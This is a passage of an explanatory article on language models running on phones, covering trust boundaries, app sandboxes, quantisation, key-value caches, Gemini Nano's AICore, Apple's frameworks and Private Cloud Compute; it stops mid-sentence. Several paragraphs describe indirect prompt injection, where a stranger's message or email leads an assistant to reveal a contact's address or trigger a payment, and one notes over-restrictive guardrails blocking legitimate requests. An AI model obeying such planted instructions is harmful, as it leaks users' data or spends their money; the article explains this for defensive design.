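# On-device language models in phones and the trust boundary of autonomous assistants

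## What is a trust boundary, and where does it lie when an assistant runs on a server?

An assistant on today's phones is software that uses a language model to answer a user's requests and to act for the user in apps. Gemini on Android and Siri on the iPhone are the best-known examples. In *AgenTEE*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) describe the traditional arrangement, in which the whole assistant runs in a data centre and reaches the user's data over the network. In a newer arrangement, both the model and the software around it run on the user's device. Running a trained model on the phone's processors, without sending the prompt to a server, is called on-device inference. Some products mix the two arrangements. Apple (2026), for example, announced a rebuilt Siri whose models run partly on the device and partly on servers it calls Private Cloud Compute.

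Where the model runs affects who can read the user's messages and who can step in when the assistant goes wrong. Engineers discuss both in terms that predate language models, and most of these terms apply to phones with little change.

### Models, prompts and tool calls

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation. Training fixes its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it continues a prompt. The model can only produce text, so it cannot open a mailbox or press a button by itself. A second program, the runtime, builds the prompt, passes it to the model and acts on the result.

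The prompt includes a system prompt, where the developer sets out the assistant's role, rules and available tools. It also includes a user prompt, which contains the request, the earlier conversation and any outside material, such as the text of an email. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority, but, as Abdollahi and colleagues point out, a model cannot reliably distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted input.

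A tool call is a model's structured request for other software to carry out a named action with given arguments. To text Anna, the model outputs the name of a message-sending tool, Anna's name and the words to send, and the runtime sends the message. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of an event mentioned in recent emails, saved to a file. The assistant has to search, retrieve information and write to storage, and the model chooses each call after receiving the result of the last one. An assistant that chooses its own steps in this way is called an agent.

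### Four terms from computer security

A **trust boundary** is a line in a system where data or commands pass between parties with different privileges or levels of trust. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives as examples the border between the public internet and a private network, and the border between two processes on the same machine. On a phone, trust boundaries separate a game from a banking app, and the phone from every server it contacts. Designers draw these lines to know where to put checks. Calls that cross a boundary often need authentication and authorisation, and the receiving side may have to treat incoming data as hostile until it has validated it.

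The **trusted computing base** is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security promise to hold. The US standards agency NIST, in its entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*, defines it as the totality of protection mechanisms that enforce a security policy. For example, the promise that a game cannot read the user's messages depends on the processor and on the kernel, the core of the operating system. It does not depend on the game, so it can hold even if the game is malicious.

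Language models fit this idea badly. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a classical trusted base is deterministic, whereas a model that correctly refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time still fails in 1% of cases, which an attacker can look for. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on tool-using agents, lists the model's weights and system prompt inside the trusted base but treats the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output other software must validate. Both can be right, because whether the model belongs to the trusted base depends on the promise being made. If the promise is that an assistant won't forward messages to strangers, the model is part of the trusted base when only its training prevents this, but not when a separate program blocks every message to an unknown number.

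**Least privilege** is the rule that every program should have only the privileges it needs for its job. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credited it to David Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Android Developers' *Permissions on Android*, Google's guidance for app makers, applies the rule to voice messages by advising that an app request microphone access only after the user presses the record button. An ordinary app has a fixed set of jobs, so its maker can list the necessary permissions in advance. An assistant's job is unknown until the user states it, and it changes with each request. Summarising messages requires only permission to read them, while replying to Anna requires permission to send one message to her. An assistant with standing access to every conversation and contact has far more privilege than either job needs.

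A **confused deputy** is a privileged program that someone induces to use its authority for a party that lacks it. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who could not write to that file told the compiler to put debugging output there, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the billing data. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its home directory, and had no way to keep them apart.

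A stranger who cannot read a user's contacts can send a text that induces the phone's assistant, which can read them, to reply with a contact's address. Planting instructions this way is called indirect prompt injection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar attack by email. A user gives an agent read-only access to summarise invoices, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The payment service can verify who called it but cannot determine that text in an email caused the call.

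### The app sandbox and the permission prompt

Phones already had strong controls over which app may read what. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* explains that Android gives each app its own user ID and process, and that the kernel stops one app from reading another's data. Breaking out of a properly configured sandbox generally requires compromising the kernel. On the iPhone, according to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, each third-party app has its own home directory and can reach anything else only through system services. Signed labels called entitlements control which of those services an app may use, and the signature prevents the app from altering them.

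Permissions give an app access to data and functions that are otherwise closed to it. Android grants low-risk permissions automatically at installation. For riskier ones, such as location or contacts, it shows a dialog in which the user allows or denies access. Especially powerful operations, such as drawing over other apps, have a separate class of permissions. Apple's *Protecting app access to user data* gives a comparable list for the iPhone, including contacts, calendars, photos and the microphone, and users can withdraw access in Settings.

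Apple's list does not include messages, and Android's sandbox does not let one app read another app's private files. An assistant that summarises conversations from several messaging apps must therefore reach them another way, such as by using integrations the apps offer, reading notifications, viewing the screen, or running as part of the operating system.

These routes are in tension with the principle behind the wall, which *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) describes as consent by several parties, meaning that an action should happen only if the user, the app's developer and the platform all agree. The digital rights group EFF found that Signal, an encrypted messenger, does not offer the Gemini integration that WhatsApp does. Yet once the user grants notification access, Gemini's Utilities feature can read, summarise and reply to Signal notifications,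 so the developer's refusal has less effect than it did.

### One request, sent to a server

Suppose a user says, "Summarise my unread messages and reply to Anna." If the model runs in a data centre, the request goes roughly like this.

1. The assistant's app on the phone collects the unread messages by one of the routes above.
2. The app sends the request, the messages and some context to the provider's server.
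3. The model produces the summary, then a tool call containing a reply to Anna.
4. The phone receives both, displays the summary and hands the reply to the messaging app.
5. The messaging service delivers the reply to Anna.

The upload in step 2 can be large. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists call and message logs, contacts, installed apps and screen content among the data that the Gemini mobile apps may collect. Encryption hides the traffic from the owner of the café's Wi-Fi but not from the provider, whose model needs readable text.

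Human reviewers read some of the chats Google receives. Google unlinks chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the conversation. It keeps other chats for 18 months by default. Turning off the Keep Activity setting shortens that to 72 hours, though Google may still have people review chats for safety during that time. The notice also mentions legal requests from governments. The upload includes Anna's words, but she has not agreed to any of this.

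It is sometimes hard to establish exactly which messages are sent to the server. EFF could find no documentation on what happens to notification text that passes through Utilities, and when it asked Google, the company named no technical limit on its own access.

If Anna wrote over an end-to-end encrypted service, only her phone and the user's phone held the keys. The encryption worked, but the assistant then sent a copy of the decrypted text to a third party. *AI Assistants* describes this as a tension between assistants that process messages and what people expect of encrypted apps. The reply also has an extra reader, and Google notes that WhatsApp's own privacy policy covers whatever WhatsApp receives when Gemini sends a message through it.

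The same arrangement gives the provider real means of defence, because every request passes through a gate that the provider owns:

- **Filters.** Classifiers can screen a prompt before it reaches the model and screen the answer before it leaves. Google names updates to its safety classifiers and model filters as one use of the data.
- **Logs.** Staff can review suspicious activity, and after an attack they can work out what happened and to whom.
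- **Rate limits.** The provider can cap the requests from each account, which hinders an attacker who wants to try thousands of wordings until one works.
- **Immediate changes.** The provider can replace the model, or edit its system prompt, in one place. Users get the new version with their next request.

Logs and filters depend on the provider being able to read the traffic, so a user cannot easily get their full benefit while keeping messages private from the provider.

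### The same request, on the phone

When the model runs on the phone, the assistant still collects the unread messages, but the runtime assembles the prompt in the phone's memory and the local model produces the summary there. The ACLU of Oregon, a civil liberties group, argues that because the device already has the messages, analysing them locally need not give anyone new a copy. Apple has said in a statement quoted by EFF that when a user asks Siri to read unread messages, their contents do not go to Apple's servers.

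| Crossing | Model on a server | Model on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Messages pass from the messaging app to the assistant | Present | Stays |
| The prompt passes from the phone to the provider | Present | Vanishes |
| Anna's words enter the model's prompt | Present | Stays |
| A tool call passes from the model to the messaging app | Present, over the network | Stays, inside the phone |
| The reply passes through the messaging service to Anna | Present | Stays |
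| Weights and system prompt pass from the provider to the phone | Absent | New |

When the model runs on the phone, requests no longer cross to the provider's server, so the provider can't read or filter them there. A filter can still run, but only if it ships with the phone. The provider also loses its log of every request and has to send corrections to each phone separately. All this assumes that the phone can finish the job alone, but some assistants pass harder requests to a server.

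The provider's property now sits on somebody else's machine. Abdollahi and colleagues list what needs protecting there: the weights, the system prompt, and the key-value cache, a working memory in which the model keeps an encoded form of the text it has processed. Someone who can alter that cache may be able to steer the model without changing the visible text of the prompt. In their analysis, the user trusts the phone, but the companies that supply the model and the agent do not. When the assistant ran on a server, the user had to trust a distant machine.

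Running the model on the phone therefore shrinks the trusted computing base for the promise that no outsider reads the messages, because the provider's servers and staff are no longer part of it and the phone already was. But the base grows for the promise that the model behaves as its maker tested it, because it now includes the phone's operating system and whoever controls it.

Other trust boundaries shift inside the phone. MacRumors reports that the rebuilt Siri draws on a Spotlight index with data from Mail, Calendar, Messages and any other participating app, and on an "app toolbox" that finds actions suited to a request. One program therefore gains access to data that the sandbox kept separate. A server-based assistant can use an index like this too, so the change comes from giving the assistant more access, and local inference only makes that access easier to accept.

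### Three separate questions

Where the model runs, where the data sits and who has the authority to act are separate questions. The term "on-device" describes only where the model runs, though people often take it to answer all three.

With the older Siri, the trust boundary could lie in different places within a single errand. EFF reports that Siri read messages aloud on the device, but sent a message dictated for WhatsApp to Apple's servers together with the recipient's phone number. The summary would therefore have stayed on the phone, while the reply to Anna would have gone to Apple. A local model can summarise email without the text leaving the phone, but the mail company still has its own copy of every message.

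Gemini can place orders or book rides by operating certain Android apps through the screen, so it has the authority those apps have on the user's phone. The experimental Gemini Agent may instead use a remote browser. According to Google's notice, the data it collects there include the cookies that keep the user signed in to websites, so part of the user's authority has then moved off the phone.

Running a model on the phone does not by itself limit what an assistant is allowed to do. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* makes a similar point about encryption, which protects stored and travelling data but cannot stop an assistant from misusing access it already has. A cautious user would want what Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called confinement, which means letting a borrowed program have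 access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. A local model that only summarises, with no tools and no network connection, comes close to this. Once it can also reply to Anna, it has a way to send data off the phone.

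## How is a language model installed and run on a phone?

Either an app's developer or the maker of the operating system puts a language model's weights on the phone. A developer can ship a model with the app or have the app download one after installation. The app runs this bundled model inside its own process. The operating system's maker can instead install one system model that many apps send prompts to, such as Gemini Nano on Android or Apple's on-device foundation model.

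The computation is much the same on both routes, but the routes differ in who stores the weights, who filters the text, and which program's memory holds the user's messages while the model processes them.

### Conversion and quantisation

Researchers usually train language models on servers, in a programming framework such as PyTorch. A phone has different hardware: a general processor (CPU), a graphics processor (GPU) and often a neural processing unit (NPU), a circuit for the matrix arithmetic used in neural networks. Developers convert the trained model into a file that software on the phone can run on these chips. Apple's converter maps each operation in a PyTorch model's graph to one that Apple's framework supports, according to Apple's description, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). If an operation has no counterpart, the person converting the model has to rewrite that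 part of it. Google offers similar converters for PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX models.

Quantisation makes the model smaller. Developers commonly distribute weights as 16-bit numbers, and quantisation rounds each one to a value from a much shorter list. Four bits can distinguish 16 values, and two bits only four. The memory for the weights, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. For a model with 3 billion weights:

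| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|
| 16 | 6 GB |
| 8 | 3 GB |
| 4 | 1.5 GB |
| 2 | 0.75 GB |

A phone shares its memory between the operating system and every open app, so it is hard to find 6 GB for one model, though 1.5 GB is feasible on an expensive phone. Quantised model files are somewhat larger than the sizes in the table because they also store scale factors, which turn the short codes back into usable numbers. If every group of 32 weights shares one 16-bit scale factor, the file grows by half a bit per weight, and the 4-bit model takes about 1.7 GB.

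Rounding the weights makes the model less accurate, and the loss grows with fewer bits per weight. One way to reduce the loss is to simulate the rounding during training, so that the model learns weights that still work afterwards. Apple did this at two bits per weight for its on-device model of about 3 billion weights, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). Rounding also changes the model slightly, so a developer who tested only the 16-bit version for safety has not tested the version on the user's phone.

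One of Apple's 2026 models saves resources in a second way. AFM 3 Core again has 3 billion weights and uses all of them in every calculation. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the request. At 4 bits per weight (a figure chosen here for illustration), the whole model would fill 10 GB of storage, and the active part would take up 0.5 to 2 GB.

On Android, the smallest useful models are about 1 GB and the ones Google ships are 3 to 4 GB in total, according to rough figures two Google employees gave at a conference (Muntenescu and Gaymond, 2026, *Gemini Nano on device*).

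### Loading, prefill and decoding

Before the first request, the runtime has to load the weights from storage into memory and prepare them for the phone's particular chips. This can take up to 10 seconds with LiteRT-LM, Google's current tool for bundled language models. Google's *Get Started with LiteRT-LM on Android* advises developers to load the model in the background so that the screen doesn't freeze. The app can also save some of the prepared data in a cache folder to make the second start faster. Apple calls this preparation "specialisation". According to *Core AI*, the documentation for Apple's newest framework, the phone caches the specialised model, and developers can do part of the work when they build the app.

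When the user asks for a summary of unread messages, the runtime assembles the prompt and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A long group chat might come to 2,000 tokens.

The next stage is called prefill. The model processes all the tokens of the prompt, many of them in parallel, and produces no text until it has finished. The user notices a pause before the first word, which is longer in longer chats.

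The next step is decoding. The model calculates which tokens could follow, the runtime picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The model produces both summaries and tool calls this way.

During decoding, the phone has to read all the active weights from memory for each new token, so speed depends heavily on memory bandwidth. At 50 GB per second, a 1.5 GB model could produce at most about 33 tokens per second, and the same model at 16 bits only about eight. Quantisation therefore determines both whether the model fits and whether it is fast enough for people to tolerate. Multi-token prediction can also speed up decoding. The runtime predicts several tokens ahead, and the full model checks them together. According to Google's *Run LLMs on-device with LiteRT-LM*, this more than doubles decoding speed on phone GPUs without lowering quality.

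### The key-value cache

To choose the next token, the model has to take account of all the earlier ones. Recomputing them every time would be very slow, so the runtime keeps intermediate results in the key-value cache. In each layer of the network, every token gets two lists of numbers. The key helps later tokens determine how relevant this token is to them, and the value contains the information they take from it. The size of the cache is:

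**bytes = 2 × L × H × D × T × B**

The 2 stands for one key and one value. L is the number of layers, H is the number of key-value heads (parallel units within a layer that each store their own keys and values), D is how many numbers each key or value contains, T is the number of tokens so far, and B is the number of bytes per number.

A hypothetical model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes of cache per token. With 4,096 tokens, the cache takes about 537 MB, more than a third of what the 4-bit weights of a 3-billion-parameter model take. The same text stored as ordinary characters would take perhaps 16 kilobytes.

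The cache grows with every token, which is one reason phones limit the length of a prompt. *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, a discussion on Apple's developer forum, gives the limit for Apple's on-device model as 4K tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words for the instructions, messages and answer together. An assistant with a week of unread group chats therefore has to select messages or summarise them in stages. Apple's engineers also reduced the size of the cache by letting some layers share keys and values. In the example above, the cache would shrink by half if every second layer reused a neighbouring layer's entries.

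The cache matters for privacy because it holds the user's text in processed form, and someone who has both the cache and the model's weights can recover that text. In the first layer of a typical model, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position. An attacker can calculate the entry for every token in the model's vocabulary, find the one that matches, and move on to the next position. So if a program deletes the messages but keeps the cache, the messages can still be recovered.

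The program that runs the model also holds this cache. A bundled model's cache is in the app's memory, where the app sandbox protects it from other apps. If the app uses a system model instead, it sends the user's text to a separate process that serves many apps, and the operating system has to keep their requests apart.

### Tools for a bundled model

A developer who takes the first route begins by choosing a model. Google's guides point to Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share models. They also offer converted versions of Gemma, Google's family of openly downloadable models, and Qwen, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The app's code names the model file, selects the CPU, GPU or NPU, and supplies the system prompt.

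Google and Apple have both recently replaced their main tools for installing and running language models on phones, so older tutorials are often out of date. The table reflects each company's documentation as of late 2026.

| Tool | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MediaPipe LLM Inference API (Google) | Running language models in apps and web pages | Maintenance only |
| LiteRT, formerly TensorFlow Lite (Google) | Running many kinds of model | Current, in version 2.x; the iOS runtime is still a pre-release |
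| LiteRT-LM (Google) | Running language models on top of LiteRT | Current; Google calls it production-ready |
| Core ML (Apple) | Running many kinds of model | Available, though Apple directs apps with the latest model designs to Core AI |
| Core AI (Apple) | Running recent neural networks, including language models | Available from iOS 27 |

MediaPipe was for some time the easiest way to put a language model in an Android app. Google's *LLM Inference guide for Android* describes a typical setup in which the app runs a 4-bit Gemma model with 1 billion weights on a phone such as the Pixel 8 or Samsung S23. Google's *LLM Inference guide for Web* includes a maintenance notice and recommends that web developers move to LiteRT-LM.

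TensorFlow Lite has been renamed LiteRT and partly redesigned. In *LiteRT*, Wang, Parikh and colleagues (2026) describe its move from classical machine learning, such as recognising objects in photos, to current generative models. Existing apps do not need to change because the old programming interface still works, but Google recommends a newer one that makes better use of GPUs and NPUs. LiteRT performs the network's calculations, and LiteRT-LM adds the other functions a language model needs, including support for conversations and tool calls.

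InfoQ's *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI* (2026) calls Core AI the official successor to Core ML, but Apple's own documentation recommends Core ML for decision trees and other older kinds of model. Apple's *Core ML* recommends Core AI for models with the latest designs. Core ML also lets developers encrypt the model inside an app, which is relevant to the theft of weights, discussed in a later section.

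Developers who use any of these tools take on a good deal of responsibility. Muntenescu and Gaymond point out that anyone who ships a custom model must test it on all the phones it should support. The developer must also add any filter for prompts and answers. A bundled model may have been trained to refuse certain requests, but no separate program in the operating system checks its input or output.

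### Gemini Nano and AICore

On Android, the system model is Gemini Nano. A system service called AICore downloads it, updates it and runs it on the phone's chips. Apps use the model through ML Kit, Google's library of ready-made machine learning functions. Some of these functions do one job, such as summarising or proofreading, while a more general one accepts any prompt, with text or images.

The main practical argument for this arrangement is that it saves space. If 100 apps each carried a 3 GB model, the models would take up 300 GB, more than many phones have, but with AICore the apps share one copy. Google can still adapt the shared model to a particular use by adding a LoRA block, a small set of extra weights trained for one task (Zhang and Couque, 2024, *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano*).

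However, far fewer phones qualify. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* lists the supported devices, nearly all of them recent and expensive. The newest version, nano-v4, runs only on the Pixel 11 series and Samsung's latest folding phones. An app that needs to work on other phones must include its own model, use a server, or omit the feature.

Google makes three promises about AICore that matter for the trust boundary.

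First, AICore isolates requests. Zhang and Couque write that it handles each request independently and processes requests from one app at a time, so that one app's data does not end up in another app's answer. A model bundled with an app doesn't need this isolation because only that app uses it.

AICore also keeps no record of a request's inputs and outputs after processing it. Taken literally, this promise must also cover the key-value cache, since a leftover cache would be a record of the input. The promise applies only to AICore, and Muntenescu and Gaymond note that the app that sent the prompt can still store the prompt and the answer.

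The third promise is that AICore has no direct access to the internet. It has to download models through Private Compute Services, a separate program whose source code Google has published. Google's *Gemini Nano* adds that AICore is isolated from other packages on the phone, except for an approved list of system packages, and that this list can change only with a full Android update. If a fault in AICore exposed prompts, AICore would still have no internet connection of its own to send them over.

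These measures protect the user's text only inside the service. A notes app can use Gemini Nano to summarize a private note and then upload the summary, because the app, unlike AICore, has internet access. All three promises come from Google's description of its own design, and app developers have no simple way to confirm them.

Zhang and Couque describe a stricter arrangement for a keyboard that suggests replies. Such a keyboard would normally have to read the conversation. In Google's design, isolated code reads it instead, sends it to Gemini Nano and produces the suggestions without giving the keyboard direct access to the conversation. The operating system therefore separates the program that reads the data from the program that uses the answer, which a bundled model cannot do for the app that contains it. This works only where the system supplies the isolated code. An ordinary app that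 calls ML Kit collects the text itself, so it has already read it.

AICore also controls when apps may use the model. It gives each app a quota, and an app that sends too many requests in a short time gets an error and has to wait. It also sets a longer-term quota for battery use. According to Google's current documentation, only the app in the foreground can make requests, although Gaymond spoke of apps processing large batches overnight while the phone charges. An independent assistant built on this interface therefore can't use Gemini Nano to go through new messages while the user is doing something else.

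### Apple's Foundation Models framework

Apple's equivalent is the Foundation Models framework, which gives apps access to the model behind Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features. In Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* documentation, an app first checks whether the model is available, which it may not be if the phone is too old or the model is still downloading. If the model is available, the app opens a session and sends its prompts.

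The app gets an object in Apple's programming interface and never handles the weights directly, so each request to the system model passes through Apple's software. A log in *Foundation Models*, on Apple's developer forum, shows a system process named modelmanagerd handling requests and reporting that one failed because the device had reached a rate limit. That request was for Apple's server model, so the log reveals little about how the phone separates local requests. Apple's reference page for the on-device model covers availability, versions and filters, while Google's account of AICore is more specific about isolation between apps and about retention.

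The system also controls how much computing each app gets. In the forum discussion on the model's limits, Ravi, an iOS engineer, reports that apps can use the model in the background, but that the system may slow them down when it is busy. This is less restrictive than Google's rule.

An app that uses Apple's Foundation Models framework does not necessarily run its model on the phone. Apple's *What's new in AI & machine learning* explains that the framework now also works with cloud models such as Claude and Gemini, and Apple's *Bring an LLM provider to the Foundation Models framework* (2026) shows developers how to connect others. Developers can therefore use nearly identical code to call a model bundled with the app, one built into the operating system, or one on a remote server. Users who want to know where their messages go need to ask which model the app uses.

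### Who filters prompts and answers?

Google and Apple both put filters around their system models. Zhang and Couque write that Google trains Gemini Nano to avoid harmful answers and includes safety examples in the training data for any LoRA block it adds. AICore then checks the prompt before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the app. Apple's filters, which it calls guardrails, flag sensitive content in both prompts and answers.

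A system model therefore lets the phone's maker screen every request, as a provider does on its server, without receiving the text. However, the filter has to be small enough to run on the phone.

Filters also block legitimate requests. Zhang and Couque write that Google's filters don't reduce quality, but in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a 2025 forum discussion, one developer complains that Apple's guardrails amount to censorship, since people sometimes need to discuss unsafe things. The person who wrote Apple's article on safe output apologises for the false positives and suggests a more permissive setting for tasks such as summarising news articles, where the summary may have to mention a murder.

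The permissive setting does not cover structured data. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer whose app produces such data reports that requests that used to work began to fail around the release of iOS 26.5, even with the setting on. Apple lists three versions of its model so far, for iOS 26.0 to 26.3, for 26.4 and for 27.0, with no new one at 26.5. If the report is accurate, Apple may have changed the filter without changing the model. One complaint is weak evidence of that, but it illustrates a risk of relying on any system model, since the app stopped working for some users although its developer had changed nothing.

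Google's terms make developers solely responsible for the safety of their own apps, even though AICore has filters. Those filters alone may not stop an indirect prompt injection, because they look for harmful content and the injection may contain none. For example, a stranger's message might politely ask for a contact's address. Blocking such a request requires information about who wrote the text and what the user wanted, which a general filter on the model lacks.

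### Bundled and system models compared

| | Bundled model | Gemini Nano in AICore | Apple's on-device model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | The app | AICore, in one copy for all apps | The operating system |
| Whose permissions apply to the inputs? | The app's | The calling app's | The calling app's |
| Who filters prompts and answers? | The developer, if anyone | Google, plus any filter the developer adds | Apple, with a more permissive setting for some tasks |
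| What can other apps see? | Nothing, as long as the sandbox holds | Nothing of another app's requests, according to Google | No documented access to another app's requests |
| Who decides when it changes? | The developer | Google | Apple |

The system model in the second row receives only what the calling app puts in the prompt. Although it belongs to the operating system, it doesn't have the system's access to messages and contacts. If the user has not let a game read the contacts, the game can't get them through Gemini Nano.

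The assistants that phone makers build on top of such models are separate from the models. Muntenescu and Gaymond explained this to an audience member who wanted to improve the answers of the assistant on his phone. An app that calls Gemini Nano uses a model but does not extend or alter the Gemini app. Any broad access that the Gemini app has to personal data comes from its own permissions and integrations.

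A bundled model enlarges the trusted computing base because the user must also trust the developer's choice of model and runtime. Anyone can upload a model to a sharing site, and a developer who picks a tampered one brings it inside the app's sandbox, where it can influence everything the app does with its output. A system model avoids this because it comes from the company whose operating system the user already trusts, but a single flaw in AICore or Gemini Nano affects every app that depends on it. A later section covers how quickly updates can fix either kind of flaw.

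An app that handles very private text may have reason to bundle its own model, even though a system model is more convenient. An encrypted messenger with a bundled model can keep the decrypted messages, the prompt and the cache within its own process. If it uses the system model instead, it gains a filter and saves several gigabytes, but it has to rely on the phone maker to isolate and delete the data. The operating system could in principle read the messages either way, but more of its parts routinely handle them when the app uses the system model.

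### A local agent loop

In autumn 2026 Google released an early version of an ML Kit agent API, which lets Gemini Nano call an app's functions and use the results, as well as turn one text into another. *An on-device agent for BikeShare using the ML Kit GenAI agent API* (O'Reilly, 2026) shows that this takes little code. BikeShare is a sample app for finding shared bicycles. O'Reilly had already given it three functions: one lists bicycle networks, one lists the stations in a network, and one finds stations near a place. These functions use AppFunctions, Android's way for an app to offer actions to assistants.

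The agent's definition has a name, a set of instructions, a switch that makes the app's own functions available as tools, and a limit of eight turns. Much of the instructions concerns which tool to use when, and they forbid the model to invent stations or guess coordinates. If someone asks which stations in New York have the most free bikes, the loop runs like this:

1. The app sends the question to the agent. Gemini Nano receives it together with the instructions and a description of the three functions.
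2. The model produces a tool call for the list of networks, because it needs the identifier of the one in New York.
3. The agent software runs that function and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The model produces a second call, this time for the stations in that network, sorted by free bikes and limited to five.
5. The software runs it and again returns the result.
6. The model writes an answer, and the app displays it along with a small label for each function it called.

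In its documentation, Google calls the component that manages this loop AgentRunner. It keeps the conversation in memory and repeats the cycle of call and result. Developers who want more control can use a lower-level class, GenerativeModel, and manage the tools and the conversation themselves.

The model chooses its own steps in this loop, but its authority is still limited. In O'Reilly's setup, the agent finds only the functions in the app's own package, so it can't read messages or order a taxi through another app. The limit of eight turns stops it from running forever but doesn't make any single call safer, since a harmful action needs only one turn. The labels on the screen show the user which functions the agent has called, but they are not requests for approval.

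None of this matters much for BikeShare, because its functions only look things up and the worst likely result is that a user walks to an empty station. But a developer could connect the same loop to a function that sends messages or makes payments, and it would then matter what checks are made before the model's output is acted on. For bundled models, LiteRT-LM by default runs every tool call automatically and returns the result to the model. If the developer switches this off, the app receives the proposed call and handles it itself. That is the natural place to add a separate check on recipients or to ask the user before paying.

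O'Reilly also found that the functions can be tested without the model. He called the station-list function directly from a computer connected to the phone and compared the result with what the agent had told him. This comparison shows whether an error comes from the function returning wrong data or the model misreporting correct data.

BikeShare's agent can run its model on the phone without a server, but its tools must go online to get the number of free bikes at a station, because that number changes by the minute.

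## What still leaves the phone?

Unlike BikeShare's agent, Siri and Gemini are hybrids. A small model on the phone handles some requests, and the rest go to larger models in data centres. According to Google's technical brief *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), assistants that anticipate a user's needs require more reasoning than on-device processing can provide.

When an assistant sends a request to a server, the promise that no outsider reads the user's messages depends on that server again, so it rejoins the trusted computing base. Apple and Google have each built a server system to keep their own staff, and much of their software, out of that base, but neither system covers everything an assistant sends.

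### Who decides where a request goes?

The software that chooses where to process a Siri request runs on the phone. TechRadar's *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that’s profoundly more capable'* describes the process as Apple explained it to journalists in June 2026. Speech recognition turns the user's words into text. A component called the System Orchestrator then builds a prompt, and at this stage the system chooses between the phone's own model and a larger one on a server. Tom's Guide lists the orchestrator among the parts that run on the device.

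Apple has described only loosely which requests leave the phone. It writes that a request may go to a server when it needs more computing power than the device has. For example, the phone identifies priority notifications itself, but it sends the description of a picture to a server that generates the image. Siri AI, the rebuilt version of Siri, works on an iPhone 15 Pro, but Apple's 20-billion-weight local model needs an iPhone Air or 17 Pro, so older phones probably send more requests to servers.

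Users mostly learn that a request has left the phone only if they check afterwards. Apple's privacy page mentions no notice when a request is sent, but users can turn on an Apple Intelligence Report in Settings and later export a file of the requests their phone sent. On Google's Pixel phones, the network logs in Settings show requests to Google's private server system. In *Android's Agentic Future*, Google also promises a history of which assistants were active in the past 24 hours and which apps they used, but this history would not show which data went to a server.

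### Acting on the phone, deciding elsewhere

An assistant can operate an app on the user's phone while a model in a data centre decides what to tap. Gemini's screen automation, a beta feature for ordering food or booking rides, very likely works this way. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes how it handles a request such as "Book a ride to the airport". With some detail from Google's privacy pages, the process is roughly this:

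1. Gemini draws up a plan, and may ask the user to confirm it.
2. The phone opens the ride app in a "virtual phone environment", which runs in the background so that the user can do other things.
3. Gemini takes a screenshot of the app.
4. A model works out from the screenshot what to tap or type next.
5. The phone carries out that step, and the cycle repeats until the ride is ready for the user to confirm.

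Google calls the virtual environment "on-device" but does not say where the model in step 4 runs. It probably runs on a server. Brooks (2026), in *A more intelligent Android on Samsung Galaxy S26*, credits the "heavy lifting" to the Gemini 3 series, and Google's technical brief describes the latest Gemini models as hosted in the cloud. Google also says that trained reviewers look at the screenshots if the user has the Keep Activity setting on, so at least those screenshots leave the phone. By contrast, Brooks says that Scam Detection on the same Samsung phone uses an on-device Gemini model to analyse the call and sends no audio to Google.

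The screenshots do not seem to get Google's strongest protection either. Google lists Private AI Compute, its private server system, among the safeguards for proactive features such as Magic Cue, which offers suggestions unprompted, but says many other features use the same infrastructure as the rest of its products. If reviewers at Google can see a screenshot, it cannot have stayed inside a system that Google itself cannot access.

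A separate Gemini feature called Tasks can also move the actions off the phone. It may use a remote browser and a remote computer, where Gemini saves files and runs code. Tasks works only when the Keep Activity setting is on, and turning it off later does not delete the data on the remote machines.

Siri AI's index of personal data and its toolbox of app actions work entirely on the device, according to Apple (2026). But Apple assigns "agentic tool use and complex reasoning" to its largest model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres. For a demanding task, the phone looks up the user's data and carries out the actions, while the remote model helps choose them.

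| | Siri AI | Gemini's screen automation |
|---|---|---|
| Where does a model plan a demanding task? | On a server | Almost certainly on a server |
| Where do the actions in apps take place? | On the phone | On the phone |
| What protects the data on the server? | Private Cloud Compute | Apparently Google's ordinary infrastructure |

### How Private Cloud Compute handles a request

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires PCC servers to use personal data only to fulfil the user's request and to keep none of it afterwards, even in logs or for debugging. Apple's own staff must not be able to see the data while the server is processing it. Any company could promise this in a privacy policy, but Apple also wants the phone to check the server before it sends anything.

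The check relies on attestation, in which a server's hardware signs a statement about the software it is running. In simplified form, a request goes like this:

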